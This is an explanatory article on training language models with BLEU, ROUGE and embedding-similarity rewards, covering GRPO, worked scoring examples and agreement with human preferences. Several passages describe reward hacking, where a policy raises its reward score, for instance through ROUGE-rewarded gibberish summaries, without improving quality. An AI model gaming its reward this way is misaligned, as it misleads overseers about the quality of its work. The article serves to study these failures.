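# Reference-Overlap and Semantic-Similarity Rewards in Language Model Post-Training

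## Training a language model against reference answers

Reference-based rewards are used to train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks where no program can check the answer. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a formula scores each one by its similarity to a reference answer written by a person or a stronger model, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. Some formulas count shared words and phrases. The best known of these, BLEU and ROUGE, were developed to evaluate machine translation and summarisation. Other formulas turn both texts into vectors (embeddings) and measure how close the vectors are. Researchers began training text generators on such scores around 2015, ran into problems, and returned to the idea in 2025 with much stronger models. The newer experiments mostly use open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which are small compared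 with commercial systems, so the results may not hold for larger models.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one) and writes by picking one token after another. Its developer first pretrains it on a very large body of text, which produces a base model that can continue almost any document but does not reliably do what a user asks. Everything the developer does after that is called post-training. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), an overview of open problems in that field, notes that much of the work on language models has shifted to post-training as pretraining data has become saturated.

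The simplest kind of post-training is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to predict each answer token by token. If the reference answer to a prompt $x$ is the sequence $y^*_1, \dots, y^*_n$, SFT minimises

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{t-1}).$$

Each term measures how much probability the model assigns to the reference's next token, given the reference's earlier tokens. The model generates no text during this process.

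Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own writing. The model, now called the policy, samples a response (a rollout), the training program computes a number for it (the reward), and an update shifts the policy's probabilities accordingly. The oldest algorithm for this, REINFORCE, moves the parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$(r(y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward of the rollout $y$ and $b$ is a baseline, some estimate of the reward one would expect anyway. A rollout that beats the baseline becomes more probable and one that falls short becomes less so. Nothing here requires a gradient of the reward itself, which is why a plain count of matching words will do.

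### Where the reward comes from

For some tasks, the reward can come from a verifier, a program or rule that decides whether an answer is correct. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented post-training recipe, named this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) required the policy to put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a fixed format so that a rule could check it, and ran the policy's code against test cases. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

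Nobody can write a program that checks answers to "how should I prepare for my first job interview?" Two good replies may have almost no sentences in common, and a reply can be entirely true but useless because it is badly organised or answers a different question. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) argue that a long answer has to balance coherence, fluency and informativeness, and that no discrete rule captures any of these. Advice, explanations and essays all have this problem.

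The usual remedy is a learned reward model, a neural network trained on preference data (pairs of responses with a label for the better one) to score new responses, generally without a reference answer. Such models are expensive to build, and policies learn to exploit their weaknesses. For these reasons, DeepSeek-AI did not use them on reasoning tasks. It trained one for general prompts, on 66,000 preference pairs labeled by another of its models, but used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. It had found that more steps could lead to reward exploitation (most papers call it reward hacking), in which the reward rises but the quality it was meant to measure does not.

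Rewarding similarity to a reference answer takes less compute than using a learned reward model. An overlap reward needs no second neural network, and an embedding-similarity reward needs only one that already exists and is usually small. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trains with BLEU but lists several good reasons to be suspicious of this approach. Good references for hard open-ended tasks can cost more than preference judgments. Many instructions have no single right answer, and one reference may not reflect everything a reader cares about. The metrics are also easy to game.

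*High-Dimensional Statistics* describes a verifier's feedback as weak but scalable and the labels in SFT as richer, and leaves open when the weaker feedback is enough. A similarity reward starts with the richer label, a whole written answer, and reduces it to one number per rollout. The formula for the reward determines what information is lost.

### GRPO, step by step

Most of the recent experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network alongside the policy, typically about the same size, to supply the baseline. GRPO instead gets the baseline from the policy's other answers to the same prompt.

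For each prompt the policy samples a group of $G$ rollouts. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 and *DeepSeek-R1* 16; the similarity experiments have had to be more frugal, with 8 for Chang and colleagues and 4 for Li and colleagues. The reward function scores every rollout, giving $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage:

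$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose four rollouts have similarity scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.30. The mean is 0.20 and the standard deviation is about 0.07, so GRPO computes advantages of roughly −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Scores of 0.19, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.21 would give the same advantages. The advantages therefore don't depend on whether the whole group was good or bad, or on whether the gap between best and worst was large or trivial.

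Dividing by the standard deviation is mostly harmless with a verifier. Rewards are 0 or 1, so there are no trivial differences to magnify, and a group whose rollouts are all right or all wrong has no differences to learn from. Similarity scores are almost never tied, so nearly every group produces an update, even when the differences are just noise in the metric. *DRA-GRPO* (2025) mentions a later variant of the algorithm that leaves out the division, which would avoid magnifying these small differences.

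In the basic version, every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. If a 300-word answer contains one false sentence but gets a high score, training reinforces the false sentence along with the rest.

The update itself maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

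averaged over prompts. Here $\rho_i$ is the probability that the current policy $\pi_\theta$ gives to rollout $i$, divided by the probability under the slightly older policy that sampled it. (*DeepSeekMath* computes this ratio token by token; the version above, for whole rollouts, is the one in *DeepSeek-R1*.) Raising $\rho_i$ pays when the advantage is positive, but only up to $1+\varepsilon$; lowering it pays when the advantage is negative, but only down to $1-\varepsilon$. This is the clipping, and it stops one batch of samples from moving the policy very far. It matters only when the trainer takes several update steps on the same batch of samples. With a single step per batch, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the ratio is still 1 when the gradient is computed and the clip does nothing.

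The last term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model, usually from the start of training. Papers call this copy the reference model, but it is unrelated to the reference answers. The divergence is zero when the two models' probabilities match and grows as they differ more. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward the policy must gain to offset a given divergence. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04 and *DeepSeek-R1* set it to 0.001. *DeepSeek-R1* also replaced the frozen copy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limits how fast the policy drifts more than how far it drifts overall.

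With a similarity reward, the penalty is most clearly useful against gibberish that happens to score well, because the frozen model gives gibberish a very low probability. It should help less against an exploit written in fluent, ordinary prose. Recent work on verifiable tasks is split over whether to use the penalty. *DéjàQ* (2026) includes it in its statement of the standard objective, while *AgentMath* (2025) leaves it out to encourage exploration. Leaving it out is safer when the reward comes from a verifier than when it comes from a word-overlap formula.

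### The same references, used two ways

SFT and similarity-rewarded reinforcement learning can run on identical prompts and identical references, so it's fair to ask what the second adds.

Part of the answer is that SFT only trains the model to continue the reference's text, never its own, so an early mistake in real use puts it in a situation that training never covered. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) named this exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. Feeding the model some of its own words during training addresses this, but if the target is still the reference's next word, it may no longer fit what the model has written. In the paper's example, the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far produced "I took a walk". The fifth word of the reference is "walk", so training pushes the model towards "I took a walk walk". A reward for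 the whole sentence avoids this problem because the policy finishes its sentence without word-by-word targets and receives a score for the result.

*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) points out that there are many ways to write a good summary. Unlike the token-by-token loss, ROUGE also makes some allowance for a different order or phrasing, so a policy can earn a decent reward without reproducing the reference.

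That tolerance has limits. An exact copy of the reference still gets the top score under the standard metrics, so the reward favours the reference's wording even though the policy doesn't have to converge on it. Reinforcement learning can also only reinforce what the policy samples. If the reference contains a fact that never appears in any rollout, SFT will push the model towards stating it, but reinforcement learning will not.

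GRPO and SFT are hard to compare fairly because they make different numbers of updates per pass over the data. In Chang and colleagues' setup, each update used 32 responses, which for GRPO meant eight rollouts for each of four prompts. One pass over 5,000 prompts therefore took 1,250 updates with GRPO and about 156 with SFT. A comparison can match either the number of passes or the number of updates, and they concede that neither makes it strictly fair.

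### Earlier attempts, 2015 to 2023

Ranzato and colleagues wanted to train small recurrent networks directly on BLEU and ROUGE. With a vocabulary of around 10,000 words, a policy that starts at random almost never writes anything worth rewarding, and plain REINFORCE never converged for them in a reasonable time. Their method, MIXER, began with ordinary next-word training, then used the reward to train the last two or three words of each sentence, and added a few more words at a time until the reward covered the whole sentence. It beat next-word training by 1 to 3 points on summarisation, translation and image captioning. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, tried to make the gradients more stable. Their baseline was the score of the caption the model would produce if it always took its most probable word. They raised the best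 result on a standard captioning test from 104.9 to 114.7 on CIDEr, another metric that compares captions with references. Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, sampled five captions per image and used the mean score of the other four as each one's baseline, which gave steadier gradients and slightly better captions. This baseline is nearly the same as the group mean that GRPO used four years later.

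Training against reference answers raised scores but often didn't improve the text. In the clearest case, a 2017 summarisation study, training on ROUGE-L alone raised that score from 35.5 to 39.1 on a set of news articles, while human readability ratings fell from 6.76 to 4.18 out of 10. One sample summary ended with "The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." but still had a higher ROUGE score than the supervised model's readable summary. Mixing the reward with the ordinary next-word loss raised readability to 7.04 and kept part of the ROUGE gain. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports a milder version of the problem, that reinforcement learning improves BLEU but "barely improves the human impression" of the translations. That comparison had only 500 examples and a BLEU gain of 0.81, so it may have been too small to detect a difference.

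A more basic doubt was whether the reward had any effect. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, raised BLEU only from 30.31 to 30.73 with reinforcement learning. In their simulations, the right word became the most probable one only if the model had already ranked it near the top, and even giving every output the same reward concentrated probability on words the model already favoured. They suspected that this sharpening explained much of the reported progress. Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, disagreed, with fairly convincing evidence. In their experiments, a constant reward produced almost no improvement. BLEU rewards added at most 0.5 points when the model had already trained on the same kind of text, but up to 6.7 when it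 had to adapt to a new kind. The reward therefore does matter, provided the model still has something to learn and its policy is good enough to find it by chance.

By 2023, learned reward models were the norm for general instruction following, but some work still used overlap with reference answers as a reward. *RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to write critiques that GPT-3 would use to revise its answers. For two of the paper's three tasks, the reward was the average of three ROUGE scores between the revised answer and a reference.

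Chang and colleagues credit the 2025 revival to stronger base models, better algorithms such as GRPO, and good synthetic references. Synthetic references had become cheap. Collecting extra ones from commercial models for a pool of 50,000 prompts cost them about $352. The base models may well matter most. If reinforcement learning mainly promotes answers a model already had some chance of producing, as the translation experiments suggest, then even a crude score has many more good answers to reinforce in a model with billions of parameters and far broader pretraining than it did in a small recurrent network in 2015.

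## How the similarity scores are computed and what they credit

Suppose a user asks when a museum opens. The reference answer is "the museum opens at nine on weekdays", and the policy samples four rollouts: an exact copy of the reference, "the museum opens at ten on weekdays", "on weekdays the doors open at nine", and "I cannot help with that". Only the copy and the paraphrase answer the question correctly, but BLEU and ROUGE-L both score the rollout with the wrong hour higher than the paraphrase. Scores based on embeddings may do better, but they have other problems.

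### BLEU

BLEU counts n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, wanted a cheap substitute for human judges of machine translation. They began with precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference. Plain precision is easy to fool: every word of "the the the the the the the" occurs in "the cat is on the mat". BLEU therefore clips the count, so that an n-gram earns credit no more often than it occurs in the reference, and the seven "the"s get 2/7 instead of 7/7. For a single candidate, the clipped precision is

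$$p_n = \frac{\sum_g \min\big(\text{count of } g \text{ in candidate},\ \text{count of } g \text{ in reference}\big)}{\text{number of } n\text{-grams in candidate}},$$

where $g$ runs over the candidate's distinct n-grams.

The fragment "of the" would still get perfect precision against any reference that contains those two words in a row. The usual remedy is to measure recall as well (the share of the reference that the candidate covers). But BLEU allows several references, and a translation that covers all of them at once is a bad one. The paper's example is "I always invariably perpetually do". Papineni and colleagues chose to multiply the score by a brevity penalty instead. With $c$ for the candidate's length and $r$ for the reference's,

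$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \Big(\prod_{n=1}^{N} p_n\Big)^{1/N}, \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r. \end{cases}$$

$N$ is normally 4. There is no separate penalty for length, since extra words already lower the precision.

Stopping at bigrams ($N = 2$) keeps the museum arithmetic short. The last column gives the GRPO advantages, using the population standard deviation. (Some programs divide by $G-1$ when they compute the standard deviation, which shrinks all four advantages by about 13%.)

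| Rollout | Words matched | Bigrams matched | BLEU | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the museum opens at nine on weekdays | 7 of 7 | 6 of 6 | 1.000 | 1.18 |
| the museum opens at ten on weekdays | 6 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 0.756 | 0.53 |
| on weekdays the doors open at nine | 5 of 7 | 2 of 6 | 0.488 | −0.20 |
| I cannot help with that | 0 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 0 | −1.51 |

Writing "ten" for "nine" removes one word match and the two bigram matches that include it. The paraphrase changes two words and moves a phrase to the front, which removes four bigram matches. So this update makes the false answer more likely and the true paraphrase slightly less likely.

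That outcome depends on the other responses in the group. If a second refusal replaces the exact copy, the paraphrase's advantage rises to 0.54, but the response with the wrong hour still gets 1.37. If the group contains three exact copies and the response with the wrong hour, the latter gets −1.73. A policy that sometimes samples the right hour in the reference's phrasing should therefore learn the right hour eventually. It will also learn the phrasing and become less likely to paraphrase.

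With several references, BLEU clips each n-gram's count at its highest count in any one of them and takes $r$ from the reference closest in length to the candidate. Adding a second reference, "the doors open at nine on weekdays", helps by raising the paraphrase's score to 0.913, well above the answer with the wrong hour, which stays at 0.756. The false answer still scores above the group's mean, with an advantage of 0.22. Because BLEU pools n-grams across references, a candidate can also get credit for combining a phrase from one reference with a phrase from another, even if the two references contradict each other.

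High BLEU scores are rare even for good text. In the original BLEU paper, a human translator scored only 0.257 against two references and 0.347 against four.

### Scoring one response at a time

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to score a whole test set. They added up the matches across all sentences before dividing, and warned that scores for individual sentences would often differ from human judgments. A fluent translation that contains "East Asian economy" scores badly if the references all have "economy of East Asia", and they relied on a large test set to even this out. Their correlation of 0.99 with English-speaking judges comes from five data points, one for each translation system or human translator. Reinforcement learning, however, needs a way to tell which of, say, eight answers to the same prompt is best. Filipek (2025) points out in *TensorBLEU* that a single score for a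 whole batch is too weak a signal for this, so each response needs its own.

The brevity penalty is harsher when computed on a single response. "At nine on weekdays" is a good reply to the museum question, and every n-gram in it matches. But it has only four words to the reference's seven, so the penalty cuts its score to 0.472, below even the paraphrase's score. The original method computed the penalty over the whole test set to avoid penalizing short sentences in this way.

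The geometric mean is a worse problem because it is zero if any of the precisions is zero. This almost never happens over a test set of reasonable size, but it happens very often in a single short answer. The museum paraphrase shares no run of three words with the reference, so under standard BLEU, with $N = 4$, it scores 0 and ties with the refusal.

Implementations deal with this by smoothing, which replaces the zeros with something small. Filipek's offers three methods. A floor puts a small constant in place of a zero count. Exponential smoothing counts the first zero as half a match, the next as a quarter, and so on. Add-$k$ smoothing adds $k$ to both the matches and the total for every n-gram length above one. The choice makes a surprisingly large difference here (the refusal stays at 0 throughout, since it shares no words with the reference):

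| Smoothing, $N = 4$ | Wrong hour | Paraphrase | Paraphrase's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.489 | 0 | −0.90 |
| Floor of 0.1 | 0.489 | 0.104 | −0.75 |
| Exponential | 0.489 | 0.196 | −0.60 |
| Add-1 | 0.592 | 0.318 | −0.43 |

The smoothing setting, which most papers leave to a footnote, thus determines how strongly training discourages rewording. It matters most for short answers, because two 300-word texts on the same subject will usually share at least one run of four words, which leaves nothing to smooth. Chang and colleagues smoothed their scores in case a text matched the reference only in shorter runs of words.

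Google's translation team had the same trouble with single sentences in 2016 and designed a different score, GLEU, for its reinforcement learning. GLEU pools all n-grams of one to four words, computes precision and recall on the pool, and takes the smaller. It doesn't multiply separate scores for each n-gram length, so a sentence with no four-word match can still score above zero. The sentence with the wrong hour scores 13/22, or 0.59, and the paraphrase scores 7/22, or 0.32.

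### What counts as a word

Overlap scores compare tokens, so how the text is split into tokens can affect the score as much as the formula does. Suppose the policy writes "The museum opens at nine on weekdays." with a capital letter and a full stop, and the scoring program splits only at spaces. "The" and "weekdays." then fail to match "the" and "weekdays" in the reference. BLEU up to bigrams drops from 1 to 0.690, which is lower than the score for a lower-case answer that gives the wrong hour.

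Sensible preprocessing avoids this problem, but it can be done in many ways. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored the same translations under several common schemes and found differences of about 1 point on average and up to 1.8, on a scale of 0 to 100. Many papers report improvements smaller than that. To address this, Post released SacreBLEU, a program that applies a standard tokeniser itself and prints its settings.

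The effect on individual texts can be much larger. *Code to Comment "Translation"* (2020), on generating comments for computer code, gives an example where tokenisation changes the score by more than 15 points under one variant of BLEU and nearly 40 under another. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) shows how this happens with glosses, which are written labels for signs, such as "GERN1\*". One pair of gloss sequences scores 10.18 when the labels are left whole and 25.61 with SacreBLEU's default tokeniser, 13a, which splits off the asterisks. Three of the seven matching tokens are then asterisks. Chat models use asterisks for bold type and bullet points, so a reward that uses 13a presumably gives some credit for formatting that resembles the reference's.

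Chang and colleagues used the 13a tokeniser. They suspect that it works poorly on equations and on languages that put no spaces between words, which would make BLEU less useful on such prompts. Filipek instead compares the policy's own token IDs, which avoids converting the output back to text. Those tokens are often fragments of words, so a match of four tokens may cover only two or three words. The resulting scores aren't comparable between models with different tokenisers, but GRPO only compares rollouts from the same policy. The tokeniser is a problem for training if it creates score differences between rollouts that are unrelated to their quality.

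### ROUGE

ROUGE approaches the comparison from the other side. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, wanted to know how much of a human-written summary a program's summary had covered, and so measured recall:

$$\text{ROUGE-}N = \frac{\text{number of matching } n\text{-grams}}{\text{number of } n\text{-grams in the reference}}.$$

ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts bigrams. ROUGE-L has no fixed length. It finds the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. If $x$ is the reference and $y$ the rollout, then

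$$R = \frac{\text{LCS}(x, y)}{|x|}, \qquad P = \frac{\text{LCS}(x, y)}{|y|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

In the summarisation contests for which Lin developed the package, ROUGE-L used recall alone. That was reasonable for summaries of a set length, but recall would be a poor reward because a policy could write more without ever lowering it. A rollout that gives the exact reference sentence about the museum and then 93 words of padding still has a recall of 1, but its $F_1$ is 0.13.

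Lin illustrates the difference between ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L with the reference "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" describe opposite events, but their ROUGE-2 scores are equal because each shares one bigram with the reference. Their ROUGE-L scores are 0.75 and 0.5. The first candidate scores higher because ROUGE-L allows gaps between matching words, and "police" comes before "the gunman" in both that candidate and the reference.

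The museum paraphrase shows the drawback. It shares five words with the reference, but the longest sequence in the right order is "the … at nine", so its $F_1$ is 3/7, or 0.429. "On weekdays" gets no credit because it moved to the front. The answer with the wrong hour keeps six words in order and scores 0.857, twice as much. The four advantages are 1.10, 0.73, −0.37 and −1.46, so ROUGE-L rewards the false answer and discourages the paraphrase more strongly than BLEU up to bigrams does. ROUGE-L penalises short answers less, however, and gives "At nine on weekdays" 0.727 where BLEU gave it 0.472.

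ROUGE-L does not penalize gaps between matched words, even large ones. A long rollout can therefore have a fairly long LCS just from common words scattered in roughly the right order. Lin's ROUGE-W gives extra weight to consecutive matches. In the paper's example, the reference has seven items. One candidate matches the first four in a row, and another matches the same four with other items in between. ROUGE-L gives both candidates the same score, but ROUGE-W gives the first 0.571 and the second 0.286.

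For texts of several sentences, Lin compares each reference sentence with every candidate sentence and counts all the reference words that appear in any of the resulting subsequences. The candidate can therefore put its sentences in a different order without losing credit. If the program instead runs a single LCS over the whole text, a good answer that makes its points in a different order loses a lot of credit. The program handles multiple references more simply than BLEU does. It scores the candidate against each one separately and keeps the best result, so a candidate cannot collect credit from two references at once.

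### BERTScore

Neither BLEU nor ROUGE gives partial credit for a word that is close in meaning to one in the reference. If the reference contains "museum", "doors" earns no more credit than "banana". In an example from *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019), the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars".

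BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. It runs both texts through a pretrained language model such as BERT, which turns each token into a vector that depends on the words around it. Every token then pairs up with the most similar token in the other text. With vectors $\mathbf{x}_i$ for the reference's tokens and $\mathbf{y}_j$ for the rollout's, all scaled to length 1,

$$R = \frac{1}{|x|} \sum_i \max_j \mathbf{x}_i^\top \mathbf{y}_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_j \max_i \mathbf{x}_i^\top \mathbf{y}_j,$$

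and $F_1$ combines them as before. Several tokens may pair with the same partner, so there is no equivalent of BLEU's clipping. Word order affects the score only through the vectors. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is enough to catch changes that n-grams mostly miss, such as "B because A" in place of "A because B" when both clauses are long.

This should help the museum paraphrase, since "doors open" now gets partial credit against "museum opens", but it should also raise the score of an answer with the wrong hour. Suppose the six shared words match perfectly and "ten" matches "nine" with similarity $s$. The score is then $(6 + s)/7$. Exact matching sets $s = 0$, which gives 0.857, while $s = 0.8$ gives 0.971. Number words appear in very similar contexts, so a high $s$ is likely. Softer matching therefore gives more credit to harmless rewording, but also to errors that swap one word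 for another of the same kind, such as a different number, date or drug.

An optional refinement gives rare words more weight. Each token's weight is $-\log$ of the share of reference sentences that contain it, so "the" counts for little and "nine" for more. This emphasises the part of the answer that matters, but if "ten" is a close match for "nine", giving the pair more weight won't change the score much.

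### Cosine similarity between whole texts

The simplest embedding-similarity reward ignores individual tokens. An embedding model turns each text into a single vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the rollout's vector $\mathbf{u}$ and the reference's vector $\mathbf{v}$:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}.$$

Developers train these models to place texts with similar meanings close together, so the score should credit an answer for being on the right subject and making roughly the right points, regardless of its wording or the order of its points. It is much harder to work out what the score ignores, because a cosine can't be broken down into a list of matches the way BLEU can be broken down into matching n-grams. The vector also has the same number of dimensions whether the text has seven words or 700, which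 limits how much detail it can hold. A wrong hour, a missing "not" or a false sentence in a long answer may hardly change the score. Whether the museum paraphrase scores higher than the answer with the wrong hour depends on the embedding model, and can only be determined by running it.

### Small differences and large advantages

Like a cosine, BERTScore can range from −1 to 1, but Zhang and colleagues found that their scores fell in a much narrower range. To make the scores easier to read, they computed the average score $b$ for a million pairs of random sentences and rescaled each score $R$ to $(R - b)/(1 - b)$.

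GRPO's advantages depend only on the relative spacing of the scores within a group, so it doesn't matter that BLEU is low for nearly all open-ended answers or that embedding scores may all be high. Rescaling the scores afterwards therefore doesn't help, but centring the embeddings, by subtracting an average vector from each before taking the cosine, can change the ranking.

A narrow range is a problem if part of the variation is noise. Suppose four decent answers have cosines of 0.95, 0.94, 0.93 and 0.92. Their advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so a difference of 0.01 in cosine becomes a difference of 0.89 in advantage. Training then strongly favours some answers over others because of differences that a synonym or a different opening sentence might have caused. If a refusal with a cosine of 0.60 replaces the lowest answer, the advantages become 0.64, 0.58, 0.51 and −1.73, and the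 same difference of 0.01 in cosine changes the advantage by only 0.07. Training on this group mostly teaches the policy not to refuse, which is sensible.

Magnifying those small differences would be right if they reflected quality. If they are random, they partly cancel over many prompts, and the main harm is wasted training. The worst case is a small but consistent preference for something irrelevant, such as a certain length or way of opening, because GRPO turns it into large advantages in the same direction in group after group. As a policy improves and its rollouts become more alike, more of its groups will have closely spaced scores, like the group without a refusal. Skipping the division by the standard deviation would avoid the magnification, but updates from closely spaced scores would then be very small unless the trainer compensated.

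The spread also matters when a trainer combines two scores, as Filipek did with BLEU and cosine similarity in earlier models. If BLEU ranges from 0 to 0.8 within a group and the cosine from 0.92 to 0.95, differences in their plain average come almost entirely from BLEU. Normalising each score within the group before averaging gives them equal influence, but it also amplifies the noise in the cosine.

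### Availability in OpenAI's fine-tuning service

For a while, developers could use most of these scores without writing training code. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a service that runs the reinforcement learning and lets the developer choose the reward function, called a "grader". OpenAI's *Graders* lists BLEU, GLEU, ROUGE-1 to ROUGE-5, ROUGE-L, METEOR and fuzzy match. METEOR compares single words but accepts stems, synonyms and paraphrases as well as exact matches, so "running" can match "run". Fuzzy match uses the RapidFuzz library to measure how similar two strings are.

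The same page lists cosine similarity, computed with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large model, but marks it "Only available for evals". OpenAI gives no reason. Developers could not easily work around the restriction, because the service runs their grading code without network access, so the code can't call an embedding service. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, which covers the equivalent service on its cloud, gives the same list without cosine similarity. Its sample configuration averages a BLEU score against a reference summary and an exact-match score on a label.

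OpenAI recommends text similarity for open-ended answers when experts have written paragraph-length references. But in its worked example, where a model answers security questions with a label and a short explanation, OpenAI checks the label for an exact match and has an LLM judge compare the explanation with the reference.

OpenAI is winding the platform down. It closed fine-tuning to new organisations on 7 May 2026 and will stop accepting new training jobs from the remaining customers on 6 January 2027. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini, the only model its guide lists for reinforcement fine-tuning. The evaluation product, the only place the cosine grader was available, was due to close on 30 November.

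## How often overlap scores agree with human preferences

In the museum example, BLEU ranked a false answer above a true one, but one invented example can't show how often that happens. Researchers usually estimate this by asking people which of two responses to the same prompt is better, then counting how often the score ranks the two in the same order. Random guessing would match people's choices 50% of the time. No score can be expected to reach 100%, because people also disagree with each other. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), researchers comparing the same summaries agreed with each other 73% of the time and with hired labelers 77% of the time.

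### BLEU on Chatbot Arena

Chang and colleagues took their pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a prompt, read answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. They started with a public set of about 33,000 conversations, released in 2023, and removed ties and conversations whose prompt or responses had fewer than 10 words or more than 512 tokens. They drew 1,000 of the rest, dropped 100 that fitted none of their task categories, and lost a few more because some models refused to write a reference, which left 889.

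Nine language models wrote the references. The strongest included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the weakest was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with half a billion parameters. For comparison, Chang and colleagues also tested two learned reward models, with 8 and 27 billion parameters, and a baseline that always picks the longer response.

| Method | Agreement with users | Approximate number of pairs, out of 889 |
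|---|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 60.9% | 541 |
| Longer response | 65.1% | 579 |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% | 618 |
| BLEU, one reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% | over 640 |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% | 660 |
| 8B reward model | 76.7% | 682 |
| 27B reward model | 77.6% | 690 |

The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the 27B model instead of 77.6%. Both numbers remain in the revision of 24 October 2025, which Chang and colleagues labelled as the final NeurIPS version. The lower number would put the 27B model behind the 8B model and only 1.4 points ahead of BLEU. The higher number is probably correct, because it appears next to the 8B figure where the paper reports the experiment.

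With 889 pairs, each rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points. BLEU's 9-point lead over the length baseline is much too big to be luck. BLEU trails the reward models by about 3 points, which is close to the smallest difference a sample this size can detect. The abstract's claim that BLEU "matches" strong reward models is therefore slightly overstated.

BLEU did have one advantage in this comparison, because it used up to five reference answers from some of the best models available in early 2025, while the reward models received only the prompt and the response. BLEU measures word overlap and can't verify a historical claim, but it gives a response credit for sharing names and dates with reference answers that are probably correct.

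### Strength and length of the references

With the same pairs and formula, changing the source of the references raised agreement with human preferences from 60.9% to over 72%. Picking the longer response would have matched human preferences more often than scoring against references from the 0.5B model.

Using a strong model to write the references doesn't guarantee high agreement, though. Gemini's references gave lower agreement than Claude's and were on average 4.5 times as long as the responses they were compared with, against 1.6 times for Claude's. Across reference models, this length gap had a correlation of −0.78 with agreement, which is strong but based on at most nine models. Chang and colleagues suspect that longer texts contain more unmatched n-grams, which obscure the useful ones.

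The brevity penalty may be a better explanation, because extra text in the reference doesn't add to the n-grams that BLEU's precision counts. With a 160-word reference, the penalty multiplies the scores of 100-word and 120-word responses by 0.55 and 0.72. With a 450-word reference, the multipliers are 0.030 and 0.064, so the longer response wins even with half the precision. BLEU with very long references is therefore close to ranking responses by length. Consistent with this explanation, Gemini's 69.5% lies between the length baseline and the result with Claude's references.

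Chang and colleagues also tested BLEU's precision and its brevity penalty separately, and neither reached high agreement alone.

Agreement rose with the number of references, up to five. It's hard to say how much of the gain came from the number alone, because each larger set also included a reference from a new model. The set of two used Gemini and DeepSeek-V3, and the larger sets added o4-mini, Claude and Qwen-Max in that order. A single Claude reference already gave over 72% agreement, so using five instead added about two points at most.

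Two of the paper's examples show that word overlap can reflect facts and formatting. One user asked for the world population in 2000, once in Ukrainian and once in English. The response with the higher BLEU score shared the figure of 6.1 billion and the language labels with the reference. Another user wanted a verdict on some financial advice as a JSON object (a structured format that programs can read) with two named fields. Both responses correctly called the advice fraudulent, but only one used the requested format, and it scored 8.7, compared with 2.7 for the other. Chang and colleagues chose both examples from cases where BLEU agreed with the user, so the examples don't show how often overlap reflects these qualities.

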